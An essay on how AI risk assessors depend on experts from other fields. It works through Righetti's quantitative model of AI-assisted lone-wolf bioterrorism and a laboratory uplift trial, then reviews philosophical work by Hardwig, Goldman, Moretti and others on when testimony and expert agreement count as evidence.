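# Trust between disciplines in AI risk assessment

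## What an AI risk assessment takes from other disciplines

AI risk assessment means estimating what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is, and how far particular precautions would reduce it. AI companies do it before they release a model, and governments and research institutes do it when they consider what to require of those companies. Most of the facts involved come from outside computer science. Whether a chatbot could help somebody make a biological weapon depends on how hard it is to grow viruses, which virologists know about, and on how many people would want to make such a weapon, which terrorism researchers study. Estimating the damage from AI hacking requires people who defend networks for a living, and evaluating proposals to monitor AI development through the chips it runs on requires chip engineers. Nobody has mastered all of these fields, so whoever writes the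 assessment has to take much of it on trust.

An expert is someone who knows far more about a field than most people do and can apply that knowledge to new questions. Testimony is what an expert tells others, in conversation or in print. Deference means adopting another person's judgment, wholly or in part, because it is theirs rather than because one has checked its grounds. A borrowed claim is one that risk assessors take from another discipline without checking it.

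### The parts of an assessment

An assessment usually starts from a threat model, which describes the attackers a system should withstand, including their means and access. A capability test then measures how well the AI model performs tasks that matter to such an attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three methods: automated sets of questions and tasks, "red-teaming" by specialists who play the adversary, and trials that compare people with and without access to the model. The trials measure uplift, which is how much more a person can accomplish with access to an AI model. Likelihood is the probability that a harm occurs within a given period, and severity is how great that harm would be. Safeguards are measures that lower likelihood or severity, such as a model's refusal to answer or a DNA supplier's check on its customers.

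Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, put the parts together as a product:

risk = how often somebody starts an attack × the probability that every step succeeds × the harm if it does

One criticism of current practice is that AI companies set thresholds for the capability of their models but don't calculate the other factors that are multiplied together to give the risk. Aviation regulators, by contrast, set limits on the risk itself. The US rule is that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Getting from a test score to such a figure takes several disciplines, and few people have tried.

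### Six numbers and where they come from

One who has is Luca Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit organisation. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) concerns a single threat model, the "lone wolf" who engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. A lone wolf here is one to five people acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, and an epidemic is an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti estimates the expected deaths per year as

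A × L × O × R × E × D

for three groups of people: those with a PhD in laboratory biology, those with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everybody else. The values below are the baseline, without help from AI. Where a cell has three figures, they follow that order. The last column matches each number to the stated fields of the six specialists who reviewed the work.

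| Parameter | Baseline | Field that supplies it | Evidence, with Righetti's grade | Who could have checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: number of people with the education and money | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Education and wealth statistics | High: official US counts, scaled up to the world | Almost anybody; Forest Crawford, a statistician, most easily |
| L: share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.05% | Virology, molecular biology | Low: surveys and interviews in which experts disagree | Rocco Casagrande (biochemistry), Jon Laurent (molecular biology) |
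| O: share of those who would also get past the practical obstacles | 65%; 26%; 26% | Terrorism studies, policing, biosecurity | Medium: analogies with other plots and crimes | Gary Ackerman (unconventional weapons) |
| R: attempts per million people per year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | Terrorism studies, intelligence | Low: a handful of past cases | Ackerman, for the public cases |
| E: chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | Virology, epidemiology | Low: private conversations and one published review | Casagrande, whose firm wrote the review |
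| D: deaths if it does | 2.5 million | History and statistics of epidemics | High: records of natural epidemics | Crawford |

The other two reviewers were Sarah Carter, who works on science policy, and Kathleen Vogel, a chemist by training who has written on biological threats. Five superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, also reviewed the estimates. None of the eleven is listed as a virologist, though Righetti interviewed some virologists.

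The first number is the easiest to check. Righetti took the number of American degrees awarded each year, multiplied it by the number of graduating classes still of working age, removed people who could not afford $10,000 to $100,000 of equipment, and scaled the result up to the world. A patient reader with no training in biology could redo nearly all of this. However, Righetti raised the count of PhDs from about 100,000 to 150,000 partly because of a comparison with private sources, including work by a biosecurity consultancy, and the reader cannot redo that step.

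The probability of laboratory success is much harder to estimate. Some experts Righetti interviewed thought that a PhD biologist would struggle with a virus outside their own speciality, while others thought that most novices could manage with online resources. Righetti found one explicit published estimate and otherwise relied on a survey whose answers spanned several orders of magnitude. Capability tests bear most directly on this probability, but their results are mixed. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people at a computer and found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

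A trial in a real laboratory followed, with Righetti as one of its senior researchers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble making a virus, using a harmless one. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Specialists and superforecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

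The trial's result cannot simply be used as a new value of L in the model. The tasks were separate and simplified, the laboratory was fully equipped, and so few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI also got further through most of the intermediate steps, and when Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models dated from the summer of 2025, so the result is weak evidence about later ones. It is more useful as a check on borrowed claims, because the parameter could finally be measured, at least roughly, and the forecast for the AI group turned out to be about five times too high.

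The remaining parameters are not based on experiments. To estimate operational success, Righetti looked at how often terrorists who sought chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had obtained them (45% of 581 recorded attempts), with plots against US presidents as a lower bound and elaborate heists as an upper bound. The public record on radicalisation is thin and probably incomplete. Some specialists told Righetti that people in the United States form the intention to use the poison ricin more than ten times a year, over thirty times the rate in public reports. Righetti, who was not a terrorism scholar, had to decide how far to defer to the experts, and gave past cases more weight than their survey answers, some of which seemed unreasonably high. Righetti estimated the chance of an epidemic by multiplying three judgments (40% × 50% × 80%, rounded up to 20%), and left out most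 of the reasoning because it might help an attacker.

Non-specialists can find some mistakes. Righetti puts operational success for STEM graduates at 50% in the text, 26% in the table that follows, and 33% in the summary, where the label describes the share who would be caught or stopped. Different kinds of average may explain part of the gap, which is small compared with the stated range of 10% to 70%. A careful outsider still cannot tell which of the three figures is nearest the truth.

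Across 100,000 simulated runs, the baseline estimate is a 0.15% chance per year of such an epidemic, or 2,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% range from 146 to 35,000. Righetti then supposes an AI system that raises the share of STEM graduates able to make a virus from 1% to 11% and also helps with planning. The chance rises to about 1% a year and the expected deaths to 14,000. The US government values a life at roughly $8.75 million, so the additional deaths amount to a loss of about $100 billion a year, which counts as severe harm under OpenAI's safety framework. A company could reasonably withhold a model based on this estimate, but Righetti's appendix makes clear that the overall value of every parameter is one author's subjective judgment.

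Choosing a threat model also takes judgment, and specialists disagree about which to use. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Al Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher, who think the field is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model". Righetti, who thanks Nelson for discussions, answers that lone wolves are the attackers least able to succeed today, so AI could improve their chances the most. Righetti adds that the estimate is a lower bound because it leaves out states and larger groups.

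### Why a claim resists checking

The people who use a borrowed claim may be unable to check it for any of four reasons.

- They lack the skill. A regulator who reads that a chip can report truthfully what software it is running has no way to audit the circuit.
- Somebody withholds the evidence. A company that announces an AI-run break-in may keep back the logs and the software flaw involved.
- Nobody can write the knowledge down. An experienced virologist can see that a flask of cells is unhealthy without being able to explain fully how (such knowledge is called tacit).
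- The event has not happened. No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, so there is no outcome to compare with Righetti's 0.15%.

Missing skills, withheld evidence and tacit knowledge have different remedies. An assessor who lacks a skill can hire a second specialist. When evidence is withheld, the assessor needs access to it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 meeting of more than fifty specialists, where participants proposed publishing general findings and passing sensitive details to selected people through protected channels. Righetti similarly offers some decision-makers further details on epidemic potential on request. A second specialist is less help with tacit knowledge, since that person cannot write it down either, but a trial can show whether novices manage without it.

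Risk is hardest to estimate for an event that has never happened. At the top of Righetti's 90% range, the chance of a deliberate epidemic is 1.4% a year, and thirty years would still pass without one about two times in three. At the bottom of the range, 0.02% a year, thirty years without one are almost certain. Thirty years without an epidemic would therefore do little to show which of two estimates is closer, even though they differ seventyfold. Assessors have to rely on comparisons with other cases, which vary in quality. Natural epidemics are a fairly good guide to how many people a deliberate one might kill, but jewel thieves are a poor guide to bioterrorists.

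Several of these obstacles can make the same number hard to check. Assessing the 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic requires virology, and the estimate rests partly on conversations that Righetti did not publish and concerns something that has never occurred. The reviewer best placed to judge it, Casagrande, owns the consultancy that wrote the main published source. The check is therefore not independent of the source, though this is no reason to doubt Casagrande's honesty.

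### Experts in one part, novices in the rest

People often rely on experts whose work they cannot check, as patients do with doctors. But a doctor answers for the whole question, another doctor could review the whole answer, and the patient usually finds out whether the treatment worked. In Righetti's model, Ackerman can judge how many people might attempt an attack but, like the patient, cannot check an expert's claims about assembling a virus. Casagrande is in roughly the reverse position. Righetti, whose background is in AI policy and security, multiplied estimates from both subjects together. Each of the three is an expert on some factors and a novice on others, and a bad value for any one factor makes the final estimate wrong.

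The panel of reviewers only partly fixes this. Every reviewer estimated all six parameters, so most of the panel were laypeople on most of the parameters. Righetti anonymised the individual answers, so a reader cannot give more weight to the terrorism scholar's figure for radicalisation. The group's medians came close to Righetti's own (0.1% a year at baseline, and 0.6% with the AI system), but the reviewers had read Righetti's draft first and spent about five hours on the task. An earlier survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters is better evidence of agreement because they had not seen the draft, although none of them has observed what they were estimating. Their median was about 0.3%, for a slightly broader risk that may also have covered laboratory accidents.

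Some of the most important quantities fall outside every discipline. The model would give fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year if AI raised only the laboratory success of STEM graduates, to 10%, and fewer than 33,000 if it raised only their willingness to try, to one in a million. If AI raised both, the figure would pass 100,000. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether making viruses easier to assemble would also tempt more people to attempt it, which neither virologists nor terrorism scholars study. Laboratory and operational success are also linked, since a person capable of the laboratory work is probably better than average at the operational work. Several reviewers pointed this out, and Righetti raised the operational figure by intuition. One reviewer found the two "too intertwined" to estimate separately.

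Murray and colleagues say that too few people are experts in both AI and a given field of risk. They therefore try language models as additional estimators, after comparing the models' results with those of human experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this idea to hacking, using simulated experts alongside a human panel. This makes estimates cheaper, but the comparison is only as reliable as the human experts' own estimates, and there is little record of how accurate those are on questions that span disciplines.

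The older approach is to let the specialists see one another's work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute showed forecasters the results of the laboratory trial and each other's predictions, and their estimates of biological risk moved noticeably closer together. Because the forecasters received the results and the predictions at the same time, an outsider cannot tell from the narrower range whether they learned from the evidence or moved towards the group.

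## Epistemic dependence: believing what one cannot check

Anyone who accepts Righetti's estimate of a 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic relies on other people's reasons, which they do not have or could not assess. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig asked whether a belief held this way can be rational, and many later writers on the subject start from his answer.

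### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity theory is correct, but has no evidence for either. A person with enough time and talent could collect the evidence for one such belief, but nobody could do it for all of them. Hicks (2023) estimates in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* that reading Wikipedia would take 143 years of full-time work, and Wikipedia is only a non-technical summary.

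Hardwig uses "evidence" to mean anything that helps establish that a claim is true, including a sound argument. The reasoning runs as follows, where A is the expert, B is the layperson and p is the claim.

1. A has good reasons to believe p, because A has carried out the inquiry that p requires.
2. B has not carried out that inquiry and may lack the ability ever to do so. B cannot judge whether A's evidence is good, and may not even understand it.
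3. B can still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. B may have asked other people in the field who has done the best work on the question, for instance.
4. B's reasons concern A, so they are not evidence for p.
5. If B's belief is irrational because B lacks evidence, then a very large share of everybody's beliefs are irrational too, including much of what scientists believe about their own fields.
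6. That would be absurd, because people would become less rational as their society found out more.

Hardwig concludes that B's belief is rational even though B has no evidence for p.

Most of the criticism concerns step 4. Hardwig defends it by pointing out that the case for p is no stronger after B hears about A's evidence than it was before. Also, if A relies on someone else, who relies on another person, the chain must end with someone who has examined the matter directly. Step 5 is less secure than it may seem because it only shows what would follow from the alternative. A sceptic could accept that most beliefs are irrational, but would then have to say the same about believing most of what a physics journal contains.

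Hardwig concludes that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, a view many readers dislike. A patient who reads up on an illness and then makes their own diagnosis will usually do worse than one who defers to a doctor. Laypeople may raise objections, but only the expert can tell whether an objection is any good, so laypeople may have to drop one that still seems convincing to them. Hardwig allows exceptions where the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Suspicions of this kind matter more to outsiders than to other specialists, who can test the argument itself. A regulator can therefore reasonably discount a company biologist's assessment of the safety of the company's model, even without being able to find a mistake in the assessment.

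This gives the expert too much authority in some cases. Hicks's counterexample is ACT-UP, a group of AIDS activists. Most of its members had no scientific training, but they knew things about living with the disease that public health officials did not. Hicks thinks the officials, though competent, did not deserve full trust because they ignored what the activists told them. Hardwig also offers little help when experts disagree, since B must then suspend belief or choose on some non-rational basis. Righetti could do neither when experts disagreed about laboratory success, because the model required a number as input.

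### The paper with 99 authors

Scientists depend on one another in much the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper on charmed particles, which are short-lived subatomic particles. One of its 99 authors, William Bugg, explained to Hardwig how they did the work. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years. Around 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places went through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 that involved charmed particles. One of these groups, with 40 members, spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data.

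The published article was three and a half pages long, and many of its 99 authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. All were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results had required it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

Hardwig reduces such cases to a chain of five people:

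- A knows m, and B knows n.
- C knows that A knows m, and also knows that o follows from m.
- D knows that B knows n and that C knows o, and also knows that p follows from n and o together.
- E knows that D knows p.

Nobody in this chain has all the evidence for p. Hardwig thinks p is nevertheless known, since otherwise most modern research would not produce knowledge. He offers two explanations of how it can be known. The first is that D and E know p "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding the claim. The second is that the community of all five knows p, so D may say "we know" but not "I know". Hardwig leaves the choice to the reader. The second option keeps the traditional idea that a knower must have the evidence, but gives up the idea that the knower must be a person.

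In a second paper, in 1991, Hardwig put more weight on character. People who cannot check a colleague's work have to trust the colleague, which *Epistemic Trust* describes as trusting that a scientist is both knowledgeable and truthful. Competence alone is not enough, because a skilled researcher can invent data convincingly. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, quotes a senior scientist whose postdoctoral researcher had invented data. She had stopped reviewing his original data because the first results were so exciting.

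### Whether an expert's word is evidence

Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects step 4. If B has good reason to think that A has good reason to believe p, then B has evidence for p, just as a barometer reading is evidence of rain for someone who doesn't know how barometers work.

Almassi also finds an inconsistency in Hardwig's position, which Moretti develops in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*. Experts get many of their beliefs from other experts. If testimony is not evidence, an expert who passes on a colleague's result has no evidence for it, and many of the 99 physicists had none for figures in their own paper. But Hardwig held that B's deference to A was rational because B had good reasons to think that A had evidence. In many ordinary cases A would have none, and B could often work this out. The inconsistency goes away if testimony counts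 as evidence.

Moretti then gives a proof, using a standard definition on which one fact is evidence for another if learning the first should raise one's probability for the second. Let E be the fact that an expert has asserted p, and let K be the fact that the expert has strong evidence for p. Moretti assumes three things:

- Hearing the expert assert p makes it more likely that the expert has strong evidence: Pr(K | E) > Pr(K).
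- The existence of that evidence makes p more likely: Pr(p | K) > Pr(p).
- For somebody who already knows whether the expert has the evidence, the assertion does not count against p: Pr(p | E and K) ≥ Pr(p | K), and Pr(p | E and not-K) ≥ Pr(p | not-K).

It follows that Pr(p | E) > Pr(p), so the expert's word is evidence for p. The reason is easiest to see by splitting the probability into two cases:

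Pr(p | E) = Pr(p | E and K) × Pr(K | E) + Pr(p | E and not-K) × Pr(not-K | E)

An expert's assertion can make a claim more probable for an assessor who cannot check the evidence. It raises the probability that the expert has strong evidence, which would make the claim more likely, and it doesn't lower the claim's probability whether or not the expert has that evidence. Suppose an assessor would give a claim about viruses a 90% chance of being true if a certain virologist had strong evidence for it, and 40% otherwise. Before the virologist speaks, the assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that such evidence exists, which makes the claim 55% likely. If hearing the virologist raises that 30% to 80% and leaves the other two figures unchanged, the claim becomes 80% likely, even though the assessor still knows no virology.

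The third assumption can fail. Moretti imagines an expert who publicly asserts a claim only when colleagues have found some evidence against it. A listener who knows of this habit, and already knows that the expert has good evidence, should become less confident on hearing the assertion. Something similar could happen with a company that vouches for a product only after outsiders have found a fault. Moretti also restricts the proof to mathematics and the natural sciences, because a leading economist who predicts a falling market may help cause one. The proof therefore does not cover claims about how many people will attempt an attack, though a terrorism scholar's opinion may still be evidence.

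Moretti suggests that Hardwig could reply by separating evidence for an individual from evidence for a whole community. A virologist's testimony can change what a regulator ought to believe without adding to the evidence virologists collectively have. Moretti thinks this reply rescues step 4 only by making it much less interesting, and that the inconsistency remains. Almassi and Moretti have the stronger argument about individual belief. But the distinction is useful in compiling a risk assessment, because five reviewers who all repeat what one virologist told them have supplied only one body of evidence.

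### How blind the trust has to be

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects to a different part of Hardwig's account. Goldman takes Hardwig to hold that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily "blind", which seems to imply that it has no rational justification. (Hardwig's 1991 paper first calls trust "at least partially blind" and later drops the qualification.) Goldman replies that facts about a speaker greatly affect whether one should believe what the speaker says. A stranger's mathematical claim deserves more belief if the stranger turns out to be a mathematics professor than a nine-year-old. Someone sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed may believe a voice describing the passing traffic, but should stop believing it if they open their eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded.

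Jurors are in a similar position. They did not see the crime, but they can find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is. Goldman then asks whether laypeople can make comparable checks on intellectual experts, and proposes several signs that an expert is trustworthy.

The two philosophers disagree less than the word "blind" suggests. Hardwig's third step requires B to have reasons for thinking well of A, and Hardwig accepts that B can ask other experts about A. They still disagree about how much such checks achieve. Hardwig thinks that a layperson's questions will expose only the more obvious frauds and incompetents, and that asking a second expert just adds another person to depend on. How far this is true presumably varies between fields, and can partly be tested by measuring how well outsiders pick out the experts who turn out to be right.

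Machery thinks scientists need not trust one another and can rely on one another instead. In Machery's sense, trusting a colleague's statement means assuming that the colleague has good reasons for it, while relying on the colleague means assuming only that they are able to have good reasons and are trying to. Even the best hitters in baseball miss more often than they hit, so a manager should not trust any of them to hit the ball but still has to pick some of them for the team. Similarly, a lost hiker may follow a stranger's uncertain directions and ask again at the next opportunity.

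This describes fairly well how a careful assessor uses a borrowed claim, working with it and putting a wide range of uncertainty around it. However, reliance in this sense justifies only the belief that a statement might be true, and a quantitative model requires a probability. To estimate one, the assessor must still judge how often experts of this kind are right and have grounds for thinking this expert competent and honest. Machery's distinction removes a bad reason for believing experts outright, but the assessor still depends on them.

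### Seeing part of the way in

The layperson discussed so far cannot assess the expert's work at all. Susann Wagenknecht's *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice* (2014), which combines philosophical argument with field observation, found that scientists vary in how far they can assess the work they depend on. A scientist's dependence on a colleague is opaque if the scientist lacks the expertise to do the colleague's work independently and assess it in depth. It is translucent if the scientist has that expertise but has left the work to the colleague, perhaps for lack of time. Many real cases fall in between.

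In translucent dependence, a person can assess part of a colleague's work but must still trust the rest. A molecular biologist who looks at a colleague's photographs of an experiment can judge whether they support the conclusion, but has to assume that the colleague performed the experiment properly. Expertise also offers no protection unless someone uses it to check the work. The senior scientist in Machery's example had the skill to examine her postdoctoral researcher's data but didn't do so.

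Even people with the right skills may be unable, in practice, to check the work they depend on. Jebeile's *Collaborative practice, epistemic dependence and opacity* examines the Herschel space telescope, launched in 2009, whose images passed through several teams of specialists before astronomers could use them. Some teams had exclusive access to their data for ten to twenty months, so qualified colleagues elsewhere could not look at it. The manufacturer of the star tracker, which measures where the telescope is pointing, refused to disclose the device's specifications, so the scientists had to measure and improve its accuracy themselves. The computer processing involved so many steps that nobody could have followed a whole calculation, although each step was intelligible.

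Somebody who reads that an AI model scored 80% on a biology test depends on the people who wrote the questions, the software that marked the answers, and the organisation that was supposed to keep the questions out of the model's training data. The question writers may be incompetent or dishonest, and the software may be faulty, perhaps because of a programmer the reader has never heard of. The organisation's rules and incentives may work well even if the reader knows nothing about the people in it, but they may also fail when all of those people are honest. A good reputation is therefore a reason to believe the biologist who wrote the questions, but it is little evidence that the marking software works. Somebody has to test the software on answers whose correct marks are already known.

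Jebeile suggests that the Herschel astronomers could reasonably trust the processed data once it was stable, meaning that users had stopped finding errors to send back for correction. This took two to four years. AI evaluators seldom have that long before a new model replaces the one they tested. Corrections can also stop because the deadline has passed or nobody is looking for errors, so a lack of complaints is good evidence of reliability only where users would probably have noticed a mistake.

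### A virologist and an evaluator

Hardwig's simplest case involves one expert and one layperson. In *Epistemic dependence in interdisciplinary groups*, Andersen and Wagenknecht examine groups whose members have to combine knowledge from different fields. They criticize much existing philosophy for ignoring differences in background knowledge.

Suppose a government asks a machine-learning evaluator and a virologist whether a new AI model would help novices to make a virus. The evaluator finds that the model correctly answers 90% of a set of laboratory questions, and has good grounds for thinking that it had not seen them in training. The virologist confirms that the questions cover the points at which beginners usually fail. They conclude that the model would give novices substantial uplift. Each depends opaquely on the other, because the virologist cannot tell whether the score is genuine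 and the evaluator cannot tell whether the questions are the right ones. Neither can verify the conclusion alone.

Hardwig's first option is that the virologist and the evaluator each know the conclusion vicariously, and his second is that they know it as a pair. *Epistemic dependence and collective scientific knowledge* (de Ridder, 2014) defends a version of the second, on which knowledge is collective when scientists depend on one another so strongly that only the group can satisfy the requirement of justification. If Almassi is right, there is less need for a collective knower, because each person's testimony is evidence for the other. Each might then know the conclusion individually, if the testimony is strong enough.

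All of these answers require somebody to have good reasons for the step joining the two halves. In Hardwig's chain, C knows that o follows from m, and D knows that p follows from n and o. Here the step is that a novice who can get correct answers to such questions will make more progress in a laboratory. The virologist knows how beginners do with a human supervisor, which may be a poor guide to how they do with a chatbot. The evaluator knows how people use chatbots but has never watched one of those users try to keep cells alive. Each may assume that the other has reasons for the joining step.

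AI models had done well on virology questions before the trial by Hong and colleagues, yet novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than those without it. The trial could have missed a modest benefit, but a high score on relevant questions is not enough to establish a large one.

Differences in vocabulary can hide the same gap. The evaluator may use "novice" to mean anyone without a biology degree, while the virologist means a first-year graduate student. They could then both sign a sentence about novices without agreeing on any claim that either has evidence for.

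Whether the pair knows the conclusion therefore depends on what "neither can explain it" means. If neither can explain it alone, but together they can answer questions about it by passing each one to whichever of them is competent, then the pair knows it in about the same sense as the 99 physicists knew their result. If there are important questions that neither can answer, such as whether a beginner would notice when the model's advice was wrong, then nobody knows the conclusion, not even the pair as a group, because the group lacks the reasons for it too.

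Even when two specialists together know the answer, they may be unable to give a government everything it needs. An official who reads their report can rationally believe its conclusion and, on Almassi's view, has evidence for it. But when the company releases a model that can also watch through a camera as a novice works, the official will not know whether the conclusion still holds or which specialist to ask first.

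## Judging an expert without judging the subject

An official who cannot check a virologist's work can still find out a good deal about the virologist. Goldman considers a hard version of this task, in which two apparent experts contradict each other and a novice with no view of the subject has to decide which of them deserves more belief. The novice might use five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how they answer each other
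- how many other experts agree with each side
- what other experts think of the two, including the credentials they have awarded
- the interests and biases of each expert
- each expert's track record

All of this evidence is harder to use when a risk is new, secret or rare, and an epidemic started with the help of AI would be all three.

### How the experts argue

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if novices cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if they can. Experts rely largely on esoteric statements, so their arguments can rarely convince a novice on the merits. But a novice can still watch two experts debate. If one answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, the most likely explanation is that the first knows more. Goldman puts much less weight on speed and polish, because a well-coached witness can have both.

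In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) doubts that novices can tell a good answer from one that merely sounds good. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also good at debating.

Secrecy makes it harder to judge experts by how they argue. A biologist who says that a released virus would probably spread may have an excellent reason but refuse to give it because it would help an attacker. To the audience, this looks the same as having no reason. How an expert argues is a more useful sign on points that outsiders can understand. For example, anybody can see that Righetti responds to the complaint about lone wolves instead of ignoring it.

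### What agreement is worth

Moretti's proof shows that an expert's word can be evidence, but not how strong the evidence is or how much a second expert adds. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to answer this, and the rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. When an expert asserts a claim, the assessor multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance that the expert asserts the claim if it is true ÷ chance that the expert asserts it if it is false

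Suppose an expert is four times as likely to assert a claim when it is true as when it is false. If an assessor initially gives the claim a 10% chance of being true (odds of 1:9), the expert's assertion raises that to about 31% (4:9). If a second expert agrees, the assessor needs to know how much more likely that agreement is when the claim is true than when it is false, given that the first expert has asserted it. This depends on how the second expert came to agree.

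| Who has asserted the claim | Second expert's ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One expert | – | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Two experts who worked independently | 4 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Two experts, one of whom checked the other's work and might have caught a mistake | 1.5 | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Two experts, one of whom only repeats the other | 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% |

Goldman's example of repetition is a guru with slavish followers. They would agree with the guru whether the guru was right or wrong, so their ratio is 1 and even a thousand of them add no evidence, although each is exactly as reliable as the guru. A follower who agrees only 80% of the time also adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. The checker in the table agrees with the first expert 90% of the time when that expert is right and 60% when that expert is wrong,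 which gives a ratio of 1.5.

A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose three independent experts support a claim, while ten people who all got their opinion from one expert oppose it. The supporters multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and the opponents divide them by only 4. A claim that started at 50% ends up at 94%.

Repetition often comes from reports citing one another. For example, a think tank might interview one virologist and report that chatbots give novices substantial help with viruses. A government report might then cite the think tank, and a company's safety document might cite both. An assessor who counts these as three independent sources will raise their confidence in the claim from 10% to 88%, although the single interview supports only 31%. The government report would add evidence if its writers had questioned the virologist themselves and would have dropped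 the claim after a bad answer. So the assessor should trace each citation back to its origin and ask what the later writers would have done if the original claim had been false.

It is difficult to check whether sources are independent when they are confidential. If two reports each rely on private conversations with unnamed biologists, a reader cannot tell whether the writers spoke to the same people, which is quite possible in a field as small as biosecurity. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices may assume independence until they have evidence against it. Goldman disagrees, because people who work on the same subject very often take their views from some third expert. For AI risk, it seems safer to follow Goldman and not assume independence.

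Levy adds that dependence is often healthy. A biologist rightly relies on evolutionary theory without having tested it, and only somebody who knows the field can say when such reliance has gone too far. Climate sceptics exploit this difficulty by dismissing the scientific consensus as groupthink. When events are rare, even experts who think honestly and independently can make the same mistake. Ten terrorism scholars who have never spoken to one another may still base their estimates on the same handful of past plots, and if those plots are misleading, all ten will be wrong.

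### Credentials

Goldman regards credentials as another kind of agreement. Examiners give degrees to students who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that the examiners consider fundamental, so a degree is about as reliable as their judgment. It does screen out many people who know nothing. But Levy points out that lasting disputes tend to have well-credentialed experts on both sides. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of the campaigns that cast doubt on climate science. A novice could ask a third expert to rate the first two, but would first have to choose that expert.

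No credential covers the whole of a question about a new risk, such as whether chatbots help people make viruses. An assessor therefore has to match each credential to the individual numbers it bears on.

### Interests

A novice can often find out who pays an expert. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues, who compared published reports on new cancer drugs. They found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

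Who paid for a report can greatly affect how much a reader learns from it. Suppose half the drugs in each group deserved an unfavourable conclusion, and no good drug got one. Then only a tenth of the bad drugs in the company reports got the unfavourable conclusion they deserved. A company report without an unfavourable conclusion would raise the chance that a drug is good from 50% to just 53%. A similar report from a non-profit would raise it to 81%. The real difference may be smaller, since companies may pay mainly for studies of drugs that already look promising.

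Experts' interests are harder to identify in AI risk. A company has an obvious interest in saying its model is safe. Saying the model is dangerously capable seems to go against that interest, but it also advertises the product. Consultancies and research institutes that study catastrophes may get more funding if people fear them. Goldman worries most about biases like these, which a whole research community shares, because the other experts a novice might consult will have them too. Levy adds that the two sides of a dispute usually accuse each other of bias. It can take an expert to tell which accusation is justified, as when tobacco companies paid for genuine research into rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking.

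### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anybody standing there that day will know. If somebody keeps getting such predictions right, the novice can infer that this person has special knowledge, without knowing what it consists of. The novice can then give some credit to people that expert has trained or recommends.

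Judging an expert by results works for repairs, because the customer can see that the car now starts. It works less well for maintenance. Levy notes that if new brake pads work, the customer learns that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Advice about rare catastrophes is mostly like maintenance. If a company restricts a model on a biologist's advice and no attack follows, the advice may have been excellent or unnecessary.

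Assessors can only look at experts' track records on neighbouring questions. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the forecast for novices with AI was about five times too high, which anyone can verify. But one missed forecast is a short record, and building a longer one requires organisers to collect and score forecasts.

### Whether outsiders can use the signs at all

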